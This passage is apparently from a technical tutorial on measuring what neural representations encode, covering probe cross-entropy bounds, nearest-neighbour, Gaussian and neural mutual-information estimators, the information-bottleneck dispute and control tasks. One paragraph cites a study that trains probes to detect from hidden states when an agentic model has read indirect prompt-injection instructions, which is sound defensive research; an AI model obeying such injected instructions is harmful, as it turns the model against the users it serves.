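Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rearranged the same identity to explain a probe's loss:

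$$\text{CE}(q) = H(C) - I(Z;C) + D(p \,\|\, q)$$

A low loss on a given label can mean that the representation carries a lot of information about it or that the probe has learned the true probabilities well. Pimentel and colleagues called the choice between these explanations a false dichotomy, and Zhu and Rudzicz replied that each corresponds to a separate term in the loss.

For probes trained on the same representation, $H(C)$ and $I(Z;C)$ are constant, so the probe with the lowest expected loss also has the smallest divergence, and choosing by validation loss makes sense. Across representations, a lower loss does not prove that there is more information. Suppose one representation carries 0.8 bits about a balanced yes/no label and its probe has a divergence of 0.3 bits, while another carries 0.6 bits and its probe has a divergence of 0.05 bits. The estimates are 0.5 and 0.55 bits, so the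 representation with less information gets the higher estimate. Zhu and Rudzicz recommend comparing each loss with the loss on a control, such as random labels, in the hope that the two divergences are similar and cancel. Nobody can check this directly, because both divergences depend on unknown true probabilities.

### What survives a finite sample

The inequality holds for expected values, which a researcher has to estimate from a sample. If the probe was fixed before the researcher looked at the test set, its average test loss is an unbiased estimate of its expected cross-entropy. The bound then holds up to sampling error, so an unusually easy test set can push the estimate above the true information. This guarantee no longer applies if the researcher measures the loss on the training set, where the probe may have memorised labels, or picks the probe with the best test score.

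Estimating the label entropy adds another error. The usual method puts the observed label frequencies into the entropy formula. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) does this with held-out data. For $K$ labels and $N$ independent examples, the result is too low on average by roughly $(K-1)/(2N\ln 2)$ bits, which makes the lower bound slightly more conservative. With four labels and 191 examples, the error is about 0.01 bits.

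*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a predictor that gives the same probabilities whatever the representation, then measures its loss on the test examples. This loss is the label entropy plus the predictor's divergence from the true label distribution, so it tends to overestimate the entropy. Subtracting the probe's loss from it therefore no longer gives a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information. *L²M* (2025), which measures dependence between distant parts of a text in a similar way, treats its result as an estimate. One advantage of the method is that both losses come from the same test examples, so some of the chance variation in label frequencies cancels.

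### From label counts to bits

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, probed five fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images. They took the vector from which the model produces its answer and trained a linear probe to predict the correct letter, A to D, for 191 questions. The letters were not equally common:

| Answer | Questions | Share | $\log_2(1/\text{share})$ | Contribution (bits) |
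|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 0.372 | 1.428 | 0.531 |
| B | 70 | 0.366 | 1.448 | 0.531 |
| C | 27 | 0.141 | 2.823 | 0.399 |
| D | 23 | 0.120 | 3.054 | 0.368 |

The contributions add up to a label entropy of 1.83 bits.

The next step is to compute a cross-entropy from the probe's probabilities. Suppose that on four test questions a probe assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05 to the correct letter. The losses are 0.15, 0.32, 1.00 and 4.32 bits, so the cross-entropy is their average, 1.45 bits. About three-quarters of the total loss comes from the last question, where the probe was confidently wrong.

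For the baseline version of the model, the average over all 191 questions was 1.151 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. Dividing by $\ln 2 = 0.693$ converts this to 1.66 bits, so the estimate is $1.83 - 1.66 = 0.17$ bits. Assuming that the four letters were equally common would have raised the starting value to 2 bits and doubled the estimate to 0.34 bits.

### How large should the probe be?

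Pimentel and colleagues concluded from the bound that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate. Many researchers still prefer small probes. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses linear probes because a non-linear probe might solve the task on its own. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that when only a complex probe succeeds, the network may encode the property in a complicated form, or the probe may be computing it from other signals, including noise. Noise can't explain success on a properly separated test set, but a probe may well do a lot of computing, and a bound on total information doesn't measure how much.

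The two sides are estimating different quantities. For a probe $q$ from a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the divergence splits again:

$$\text{CE}(q) - H(C \mid Z) = \big[H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid Z) - H(C \mid Z)\big] + \big[\text{CE}(q) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid Z)\big]$$

The first bracket is the V-entropy gap, and the second is the extra loss that arises because training on finite data did not find the family's best predictor. Both brackets are errors when estimating total information, and a larger family reduces the first. When estimating usable information, only the second is an error, and a larger family changes the quantity being estimated. In the exclusive-or example, a linear probe's estimate of 0 bits is correct for the information that linear predictors can use, but 1 bit too low for mutual information.

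Pimentel and colleagues conceded that simple probes may show whether information is in a form that later users can easily exploit, but they thought ease of extraction still needed a rigorous definition.

A larger probe may do worse even at estimating total information, because the second bracket can grow faster than the first shrinks. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tests whether probes can detect from a model's vectors that it has read malicious instructions hidden in its input. On held-out data, linear probes on four layers had AUC scores of 0.948 to 0.972, while ordinary neural-network probes scored 0.892 to 0.947. All the probes used the same learning rate and number of training passes, so more tuning might have helped the larger ones.

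Reporting results from several families of probes is most informative. Huang and colleagues measured how well image transformers encode which features belong to the same object, for example whether a scene contains a red square and a blue circle or the reverse. The vector that summarises the whole image held less than half of this information, and a quadratic probe, which can multiply pairs of entries, could recover most of what it held. An attention probe reading the vectors for all parts of the image recovered almost all of the information. Using a second family can also show whether a conclusion is robust. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that linear probes became worse at identifying an opponent's type as the inference required more steps, and so did a probe with two hidden layers.

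### How the estimate goes wrong

*Overfitting* is the most common problem. When a vector has more entries than there are training examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. Zhang and colleagues' vectors had 2,048 entries, and each probe had only about 153 training questions. The typical sign of overfitting is a training loss far below the test loss. Another sign is that test performance falls when the probe receives more of the vector's entries, since extra entries cannot remove information. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues allowed for such falls by reporting the best score from any subset of the entries. More data usually helps, as does stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Conversely, *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) argues that a probe cannot memorise labels that far outnumber the bits its parameters can store, so high accuracy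 even on the training set must come partly from the model.

Overfitted probes also tend to be overconfident. For two of Zhang and colleagues' five models, the cross-entropy was about 2.8 bits. Giving each letter a probability of one quarter would have produced a cross-entropy of only 2 bits, so the probes must have given some correct answers very low probabilities. For a third model, the probe predicted the right letter 66% of the time, yet its cross-entropy was 1.89 bits, more than the label entropy. The estimate was therefore −0.06 bits, which the researchers rounded up to zero. They attributed the high cross-entropy to low-confidence predictions from a smoother representation, but overconfidence is at least as plausible with so few training examples.

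Either way, zero is too low. Suppose someone keeps only the letter that the probe chose and gives it a probability of 0.66, with 0.113 for each of the others. The cross-entropy is then

$$0.66 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.66} + 0.34 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.113} = 1.46 \text{ bits}$$

and the estimate rises to 0.36 bits. The same correction raises the baseline model's estimate from 0.17 to 0.45 bits. (These figures are slightly optimistic because the accuracies come from the test questions themselves.)

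*Calibration* adjusts a probe's probabilities to match how often its predictions are right. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the probe's scores by one number chosen on validation data. This leaves the predicted labels unchanged and keeps a linear probe linear. Calibration is also necessary after training on artificially balanced classes. In the chain-of-thought study, inserting a vector from Llama's written reasoning into a run without reasoning led to the correct answer only 17% of the time, which gives a label entropy of 0.66 bits. The probes were trained on balanced sets, which doesn't harm the ranking score that the study reports. But a probe that had learned only 50/50 odds would have a loss of 1 bit per example, giving an information estimate of 0.66 − 1 = −0.34 bits.

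Overconfidence instead makes the information estimate too high if a researcher never compares the predictions with the true labels. *Concept Component Analysis* measures remaining uncertainty as the entropy of the probe's own predicted probabilities. A probe that puts 99% on one of two answers has an entropy of 0.08 bits even if it is guessing at random, when its cross-entropy on a balanced label would be 3.33 bits. The study's low entropies therefore show that the probes were confident, but they are reliable estimates of the remaining uncertainty only if the probes were well calibrated.

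A negative estimate means the probe predicted the labels worse than their frequencies alone would. The estimate is still a valid lower bound, but it is uninformative and does not show that the information is absent. Replacing negative values with zero hides differences between models. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the models' accuracy on the questions had a correlation of −0.96 with cross-entropy, but only 0.58 with the estimate when negative values were set to zero.

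A probe has few examples from which to learn the probabilities of rare classes. Only 23 of the 191 questions had the answer D, which leaves about 18 for training and five for testing in each fold. A few confident errors on such a class can dominate the average loss, so it helps to report the loss for each class, keep class proportions similar across folds and merge classes that are too small to learn.

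*Leakage between splits* is more dangerous because it raises the estimate, which may then no longer be a lower bound. If near-copies of test examples appear in the training set, the probe can memorize their labels. A researcher can check for this by splitting the data again by question, document or speaker. If the estimate drops sharply, the first split probably leaked.

Three further checks show how far to trust a number:

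- Repeated seeds show how much the result depends on the probe's random starting weights. Zhu and Rudzicz averaged over four. Averaging the probes' probabilities before computing the loss is even better, since the result is never worse than the average of their separate losses.
- A confidence interval shows the effect of a limited test set. If the loss on the 191 questions had a standard deviation of 1.5 bits, the standard error would be 0.11 bits, and a 95% interval around the estimate of 0.17 would include zero. When examples come in groups, the researcher should resample whole groups.
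- A learning curve plots the estimate against the number of training examples. If it is still rising at the end, more data would probably give a higher estimate.

### An application to a large language model

Dai and colleagues applied the procedure to the language model Tulu2-7B. They trained a linear probe on the vectors from each layer to predict the next token in reference solutions to competition mathematics problems, keeping all the tokens from one problem in the same fold. The probe's loss was already lower than the constant predictor's in the early layers, and the difference grew with depth before levelling off.

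They then trained the model further in several ways, some of which used part of the problems as training data. The estimates changed by only −0.14 to +0.07 bits per token. To find out whether the model had stored more about the problems it trained on, they subtracted the average change for the other problems from the average change for those problems. In one comparison, the difference at layer 8 was 0.031 bits on one problem set, with a 95% interval from 0.011 to 0.052. At layer 4, and at both layers on the second problem set, the intervals included zero.

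Dai and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds on the information in the vectors. They limited the rank of the probe's weight matrix, which restricts the patterns the probe can use, and they expect the model's own output layer to predict better than the probe at the last layer. Differences between versions of the model are more reliable than the individual estimates. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the constant predictor may noticeably overstate the label entropy, but they used the same one for every version, so its error cancels in the comparison.

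## Estimating information without a probe

A probe needs a label with a manageable number of values. Some questions involve no such label, such as how much of the whole input a layer retains or how much information two layers share. For these, researchers estimate mutual information directly from a sample of pairs, by counting, by measuring distances or by fitting a model of the joint distribution. These methods also work with labels, where they can be used to check a probe's estimate. They all estimate total information, so none of them measures how much a linear classifier could use.

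### Bins and kernels

The simplest method cuts the range of each entry of the vector into intervals, called *bins*. Two vectors count as equal if they fall in the same bin in every entry. With $T$ for the binned vector and $\hat p$ for frequencies in the sample, the estimate is

$$\hat I(T;C) = \sum_{t,c} \hat p(t,c)\,\log_2 \frac{\hat p(t,c)}{\hat p(t)\,\hat p(c)}$$

Binning becomes unreliable when vectors have many entries, because the number of possible cells grows quickly. With 30 bins per entry, one entry gives 30 cells and ten entries give about 590 trillion. If 1,000 vectors each land in a cell of their own, each occupied cell contains a single label, and the estimate for a balanced yes/no label is 1 bit, even if the labels are random.

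A *kernel density estimate* replaces the bins with a Gaussian bump around each vector, which amounts to adding noise $\varepsilon$ of variance $\sigma^2$ to each entry. For $N$ equally likely inputs, the noisy vectors follow a mixture of $N$ Gaussians. Its entropy has no exact formula, but Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017) derived bounds that need only the distances between vectors. The upper bound on the information about the input is

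$$I(X; Z+\varepsilon) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log_2 \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The inner average is roughly the share of inputs whose vectors lie close to $z_i$, where $\sigma$ defines "close". If 1,024 inputs form eight tight, equal clusters, that share is 1/8 and the estimate is 3 bits. If all 1,024 vectors are far apart, the estimate is 10 bits. The information about a label is the estimate for all inputs minus the average of the estimates computed within each class. If two classes contain four of the eight clusters each, that gives 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

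### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004) avoided choosing a fixed width. Their estimator, usually called KSG, adapts to how densely the examples lie:

1. For each example $i$, find the distance $\epsilon_i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The distance between two examples is the larger of the distance between their $x$ parts and the distance between their $z$ parts.
2. Count the other examples whose $x$ part is closer than $\epsilon_i$, and call the number $n_x(i)$. Do the same for the $z$ part to get $n_z(i)$.
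3. Compute, in nats,

$$\hat I(X;Z) = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[\psi(n_x(i)+1) + \psi(n_z(i)+1)\big]$$

The digamma function $\psi$ is close to the natural logarithm, so each example contributes roughly $\log_2 (kN / n_x n_z)$ bits. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $k = 5$, $kN$ is 5,000. If the variables are independent, about 71 examples will be close in $x$ and 71 in $z$. Since $71 \times 71$ is also about 5,000, the estimate is near zero. If only 25 are close in each, the estimate is about 3 bits.

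For labels, Ross (2014) proposed a variant that finds the $k$-th nearest neighbour with the same label and counts how many examples of any label lie at least as close. Some leakage scores for concept models use nearest-neighbour estimates.

The KSG estimate cannot exceed $\psi(N) - \psi(k)$, which is 7.8 bits in this example, because neither count can be less than $k-1$. KSG also relies on the density being roughly even within each neighbourhood. This condition often fails in a space with hundreds of dimensions, because the nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than any other point.

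### Gaussian formulas

If two variables have a joint Gaussian distribution, their correlation $\rho$ determines the mutual information. For two vectors, *canonical correlation analysis* finds the weighted sum of each vector's entries that correlate most strongly with each other, then the next such pair among sums uncorrelated with the ones already found, and so on. The information is the total over the pairs:

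$$I(X;Z) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2(1-\rho_i^2)$$

A single correlation of 0.9 corresponds to 1.20 bits. The formula takes little compute and needs no tuning, but it detects only linear dependence. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) tested it in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* on ten-dimensional Gaussian vectors, where it gave the correct value. When they cubed one of the two vectors, the formula no longer gave the correct value, although the mutual information was unchanged because cubing is invertible.

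The formula also fails on small samples. When the two vectors together have at least as many entries as there are examples, some weighted sums of their entries correlate perfectly by chance, and the formula gives infinity. Large estimates are sensitive to small errors even when each vector has only one entry. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, point out that a correlation of 0.999999 corresponds to 6.56 nats, or 9.5 bits. An error of one millionth, about the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic, could raise that correlation to 1 and make the estimate infinite.

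For a label, it is more natural to fit one Gaussian to the vectors of each class. All the vectors together then follow a *Gaussian mixture*, and

$$I(Z;C) = h(Z) - \sum_c p(c)\, h(Z \mid C=c), \qquad h(Z \mid C=c) = \tfrac12 \log_2\!\big[(2\pi e)^d \det \Sigma_c\big]$$

Here $h$ is *differential entropy* (entropy for continuous variables), $d$ is the number of entries in $Z$, and $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance matrix of class $c$. To estimate $h(Z)$, a researcher draws random vectors from the mixture and averages the negative log of the mixture's density at those vectors. For two equally common classes whose means differ by two standard deviations in a single entry, the information estimate is about 0.49 bits.

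### Neural lower bounds

Instead of assuming a distribution, a researcher can train a network, called a *critic*, to tell genuine pairs from shuffled ones. The critic gives each pair a score $T(x,z)$. MINE (mutual information neural estimation) adjusts the critic to maximise the right-hand side of

$$I(X;Z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{genuine}}[T(x,z)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(x,z)}\big]$$

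The exponential makes this unstable. A very rare shuffled pair with a very large score can dominate the true average, and a sample that misses it overestimates the information. A variant called SMILE limits the scores to a fixed range.

InfoNCE, which many image and text models also use as a training objective, turns the problem into multiple choice. Given a batch of $K$ genuine pairs, the critic has to match each $x_i$ with its own $z_i$ among the $K$ candidates:

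$$I(X;Z) \;\ge\; \log_2 K + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log_2 \frac{e^{T(x_i,z_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{T(x_i,z_j)}}\right]$$

The fraction is a probability, so its logarithm is never positive and the estimate cannot exceed $\log_2 K$. This limit is 8 bits for a batch of 256, and reaching 16 bits would take a batch of 65,536. When Abdelaleem and colleagues used batches of 128, InfoNCE levelled off at about 7 bits however far they raised the true value.

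### Flows and diffusion models

Researchers can also use generative models to estimate mutual information. A *normalising flow* is an invertible network trained to turn complicated data into a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian. Invertible maps preserve mutual information, so a researcher can pass each variable through its own flow and apply the formula for Gaussian mutual information to the results. The formula is wrong if the results are not jointly Gaussian, which can happen even when each is Gaussian on its own.

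A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from data. To do so it learns the *score*, the direction in which the probability density of the noisy data rises fastest. The estimator MINDE learns the score of a noisy $z$ both with knowledge of $x$ and without it, and adds up the squared differences over all noise levels $t$:

$$I(X;Z) \approx \int_0^{\tau} \frac{g(t)^2}{2}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert s(z_t, t \mid x) - s(z_t, t)\big\rVert^2\, dt$$

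where $g(t)$ sets how fast the noise grows. If $x$ is irrelevant, the two scores agree and the estimate is zero. The method has no ceiling like InfoNCE's, but it requires training a full diffusion model. Foresti and colleagues also identify a bias: the model never sees data entirely free of noise, so it misses dependence that even slight noise destroys.

### A limit on every guaranteed lower bound

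McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that large amounts of information cannot be certified from samples alone. Consider any method that turns $N$ examples into a lower bound and is right at least 99% of the time whatever the distribution. For $N \ge 50$, with probability at least 96%, its answer will be no larger than

$$2 \ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

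The proof replaces a variable that has a huge number of possible values with one that has far fewer. The replacement keeps the most common values and spreads the remaining probability evenly over a further set of a few times $N^2$ values. A sample of $N$ from either variable will probably contain none of the rare values twice, so the pattern of repeats looks the same. But the replacement has only on the order of $N^2$ possible values, so its entropy, and hence its mutual information with any other variable, is at most about $2\ln N$ plus a constant. A lower bound that holds for the replacement must therefore be small for the original as well.

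The limit is 34 bits with 10,000 examples and 47 bits with a million. This seriously restricts how much information about the input can be measured, because a photograph or a paragraph can easily contain hundreds of bits, and certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion examples. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) describe a practical consequence in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*. The information shared by successive video frames grows with the number of objects in the scene, but models trained to maximise such lower bounds often capture only a few objects, because those are enough to identify the right frame.

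The limit seldom matters for a label with few classes. A label with 200 bird species carries at most 7.64 bits, far below what could be certified with a few thousand examples.

The theorem covers only guarantees that hold for every distribution. A Gaussian formula can give a larger estimate because it assumes a particular distribution. McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee and estimating information as the difference between two cross-entropies, which generalises the probe method to variables whose entropy is unknown. They also found an error in the original analysis of MINE, under which a modest number of examples was enough for accurate estimates. The corrected number grows exponentially with the range of the critic's scores.

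### Infinite information in a deterministic layer

Measuring information about the input raises a deeper problem than sample size. A real number has infinitely many digits, and a layer that computes its vector without randomness generally passes on infinitely many of them, even if it is narrower than the input. The mutual information between a continuous input and such a layer is then infinite. If the input instead comes from a finite list, such as a dataset, the mutual information is the entropy of the list, for the same reason as with BERT's distinct vectors. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) note in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that this holds for almost all weights when the activation function always increases, as tanh does.

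Neither value depends on what the network has learned. If an estimate is finite for a continuous input, or changes during training for a finite list of inputs, the cause is the bins or the noise. An activation spread evenly between −1 and 1 has 4.9 bits of entropy with 30 bins, 5.9 with 60 and 6.9 with 120, and the entropy keeps growing as more bins are used. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment with 4,096 equally likely inputs and ever smaller bins. The curves of estimated information, which had risen and fallen during training, flattened out at 12 bits, the entropy of the inputs.

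This problem also affects studies of concepts. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) studied why some concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then use them to predict the task label, lose accuracy on the task. They proposed tracking how much information the learned concepts carry about the input and about the task label during training. The information about the label cannot exceed the label's entropy, but in a deterministic network the information about the input has no meaning until someone specifies the noise or the bins.

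### The dispute over compression

That experiment with 4,096 inputs came from a long debate about how networks learn. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) that training has two phases. Layers first gain information about the label, then slowly lose information about the input. They called this loss *compression* and attributed it to the random fluctuations of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data. They argued that compression helps networks generalise to new data.

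In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reran the experiment with the original code. The network had seven small layers and classified 12-bit strings, and the estimator sorted each neuron's output into 30 bins. With tanh activations, they saw compression. When they switched to ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, information about the input only rose. ReLU networks also showed no compression in larger experiments with kernel and nearest-neighbour estimates.

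A model with one tanh neuron explains the difference. The true information stays infinite as the neuron's weight grows, but the binned estimate changes. When the weight is small, the outputs all lie near zero and occupy few bins. As it grows, the outputs spread out and the estimate rises. When it is very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so almost all fall into the two outermost bins and the estimate drops to about 1 bit.

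In testing the other claims, Saxe and colleagues found that training on all the data at once, without random batches, produced similar compression. Linear networks, for which they could compute the information exactly under an assumed noise level, generalised without compressing.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that the critics had estimated the information badly. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) again reported compression, using bins and noise that adapt to a layer's activity. Such disagreements are hard to settle because the noise is not part of the network. Doubling a layer's outputs and halving the next layer's weights leaves a ReLU network's predictions unchanged, but it can raise the estimate by up to 1 bit per entry if the noise stays the same size.

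Goldfeld and colleagues removed the ambiguity by adding a small amount of Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron during both training and use. The information is then finite and depends on the weights. Modest noise barely affected accuracy on handwritten digits. A network with a noise level of 0.1 made 51 errors on average, against 50 without noise, though a level of 0.5 raised this to 2,200. Estimating the information took a lot of computation. In one experiment, their theorem required 4 billion samples for an error of about 0.8 nats, although the estimate had already stabilised at 4 million.

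Some of these noisy networks compressed and some did not, but in both cases the information fell as the vectors clustered more tightly. For example, with four equally likely inputs, three of them from the same class, a layer carries 2 bits about the input if the noise leaves all four distinguishable, and 0.81 bits if the three from the same class merge. Goldfeld and colleagues found the same clustering in deterministic networks and showed that the binned estimate measures it.

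So the original experiments recorded a real change in geometry. Mutual information with the input did not fall, and in those networks it could not have. Some networks generalise without compression, so compression is not necessary for generalisation. Networks may still keep irrelevant details in a less usable form. When Saxe and colleagues gave a network some inputs that mattered for the task and some that did not, the estimated information about the irrelevant inputs fell while the total rose. This happened during the initial fitting, not in a later phase.

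### How well the estimators do on known cases

To test an estimator, researchers need data whose mutual information they know. Foresti and colleagues generated synthetic variables with between 0 and 10 nats of shared information, and paired real images so that the two images in a pair share only their class. With ten equally common classes, each pair shares $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. The table gives the average errors in that case, converted to bits. The digits are raw images of 784 pixels, and the embeddings are vectors that an image network computed from small colour photographs.

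| Estimator | Raw digits | Embeddings, 16 entries | Embeddings, 512 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | Too slow | 0.00 | Too slow |
| MINE | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | Too slow | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MINDE, one variable diffused | 0.74 | 0.17 | Unstable |
| MINDE, both variables diffused | Unstable | 9.38 | Unstable |

No method was the most accurate in every setting. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate on low-dimensional synthetic data and needed the least computation. But WKL, a second nearest-neighbour estimator, had an error equal to the true value at every level on the 16-entry embeddings, as if it had always returned zero. Diffusion estimators did best on high-dimensional data with a lot of information. Even so, on two 64-dimensional distributions that both contained 128 nats, MINDE estimated about 100 nats for one and 50 for the other. The two distributions had the same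 dependence between variables and differed only in the shape of each variable's own distribution.

The results in the embedding columns are encouraging for measuring representations. MINE and InfoNCE were accurate to within a few hundredths of a bit on vectors of 512 entries, but MINE did poorly on raw pixels. Foresti and colleagues conclude that compressing the data first helps even neural estimators. However, the embedding test is easy because the pairs share only a class, which the vectors already reveal clearly. Information about a subtle concept could be much harder to estimate.

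Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that information can be estimated reliably even from long vectors, as long as the dependence between the variables involves few dimensions. They embedded ten hidden variables in vectors of 500 entries and got reliable estimates from as few as 256 examples. Labels with few classes fit this condition well, because all the information a vector carries about a label with $K$ classes can be summarised in $K-1$ numbers, the log-odds of the classes.

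The protocol works with any neural estimator. It stops training before the critic overfits, repeats the estimate on smaller subsets of the data, and extrapolates the trend to an infinite sample. It reports a confidence interval, or a warning if the estimates from the subsets differ too much to extrapolate. On a standard suite of 40 test distributions, it matched or beat the usual estimators and was the only method to flag its own unreliable answers. It does not help when the dependence between the variables is itself high-dimensional.

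The true amount of information is uncertain in some test cases. When Abdelaleem and colleagues passed both variables through random networks, every estimator gave a value below the original. Those networks are not fully invertible, so some of the shortfall may be information lost in the networks.

### How much a task vector reveals about its task

A researcher can estimate information without a probe when the structure of the problem supplies the distribution, as in a study of small transformers. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer models on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state *Markov chains*, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A model can predict well by working out which chain produced the sequence so far. In models that had memorised the chains, the second attention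 layer averaged the embeddings of every pair of neighbouring states, producing what Gibson and colleagues call a *task vector*.

They asked how many bits this vector carries about the identity of the chain. With $K$ equally likely chains the maximum is $\log_2 K$, or 7 bits for 128 chains. They estimated it in four steps:

1. Feed the model all 100 possible two-state sequences and store the embedding of each pair.
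2. For each chain, use its known pair probabilities to work out the mean and covariance of the average embedding over a sequence of length 128. An average of that many terms is approximately Gaussian.
3. Project the result onto the directions that account for 90% of the variance, which left at most 32 dimensions.
4. Apply the Gaussian-mixture formula, with 1,000 random draws to estimate the entropy of the mixture.

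During training, the information rose towards the maximum. This suggests that the earlier layers learn to build a vector that distinguishes the chains, and results from linear decoders supported this interpretation.

The figure describes an idealised task vector, because the calculation treats neighbouring pairs as independent and the attention as perfectly even. The estimate also depends on the projection. For 64 chains, it dropped late in training when the number of retained dimensions fell. Gibson and colleagues thought this drop was probably an artefact of how they estimated the embeddings, and left the 64-chain case out of their plot.

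### Checking an estimate

The ways in which these methods fail suggest some inexpensive checks:

- Shuffle the labels and run the estimator again. The true information is now zero, so whatever remains is bias. Repeating this many times shows how large an estimate can be by chance. It would expose the binned estimate of 1 bit for random labels at once.
- Create a label with a known answer from the real vectors. For example, split one entry at its median and flip 10% of the resulting yes/no labels at random. The vectors then carry 0.531 bits about the label, as in the earlier worked example. An estimator that misses this value will hardly do better on a real concept, which is likely to depend on the vector in a more complicated way.
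- Vary the number of examples, as with a probe's learning curve. Here a steady trend in either direction is a warning. An estimate close to $\log_2 K$ for InfoNCE, or to $\log_2 (N/k)$ for KSG, may only reflect the ceiling.
- Append entries of pure noise to the vectors, or multiply all the entries by two. Neither changes the mutual information. If the estimate moves, it depends on the dimension or the scale of the vectors, and comparing layers of different widths with it would be unsafe.

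## Setting baselines for an information estimate

A figure in bits means little without a comparison to what a simpler source supplies. Pimentel and colleagues found 3.38 bits about English part of speech in multilingual BERT's vectors, but fastText's context-free vectors carried 3.22. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so knowing the word provides most of the information about its part of speech. Only the 0.16-bit difference is evidence that BERT uses context.

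### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The weakest baseline is shuffling the labels, which exposes mistakes such as testing on the training examples. But shuffling breaks the link between a word and its usual label, so it can't show whether a probe has just memorised that link.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a *control task*, in which the labels are random but a probe can still learn them. For each distinct word, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely, and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. For example, "love" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it appears. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word from its vector and memorising its tag, so it cannot learn the tags of words missing from the training data. They defined *selectivity* as a probe's accuracy on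 the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers that read context, and an untrained network with random weights that took ELMo's context-free word vectors as input:

| Probe | Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
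| 10 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with 1,000 hidden units added 0.1 points on the real tags and over 20 on the random ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did. (Voita and Titov later reran these tasks with description length, which needs no such tuning.)

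The last two rows are the best evidence for using control tasks. A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on an untrained network. But the probe is much worse at recognising words from the second layer, so Hewitt and Liang argued that its accuracy there must depend more on something ELMo learned.

Researchers still use the method, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), and have adapted it to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses probes to predict whether a vector from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when inserted into a run without reasoning. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The study's control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which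 preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between vectors and labels. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### The argument over selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probing needs baselines but objected to using control tasks. A control task gives a word like "love" the same tag everywhere, which removes the ambiguity that makes part-of-speech tagging interesting. A lookup table with no learned parameters therefore solves it as well as any model can. They also asked why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since learning a language involves memorising many words.

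The two groups also interpreted the same errors differently. The larger probe often labelled singular proper nouns as plural when they ended in "-s", as with "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspected that this probe was combining cues in a way that misrepresented the model. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the larger probe made fewer errors overall, so the weaker one was more likely to mislead.

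Another problem is that the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the usual classifier with a prompt, which scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. By selectivity, it was the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. A vector that clearly identifies its word makes the control task easier for any probe. Because such a vector determines the random tag, its mutual information with the tag equals the tag's full entropy.

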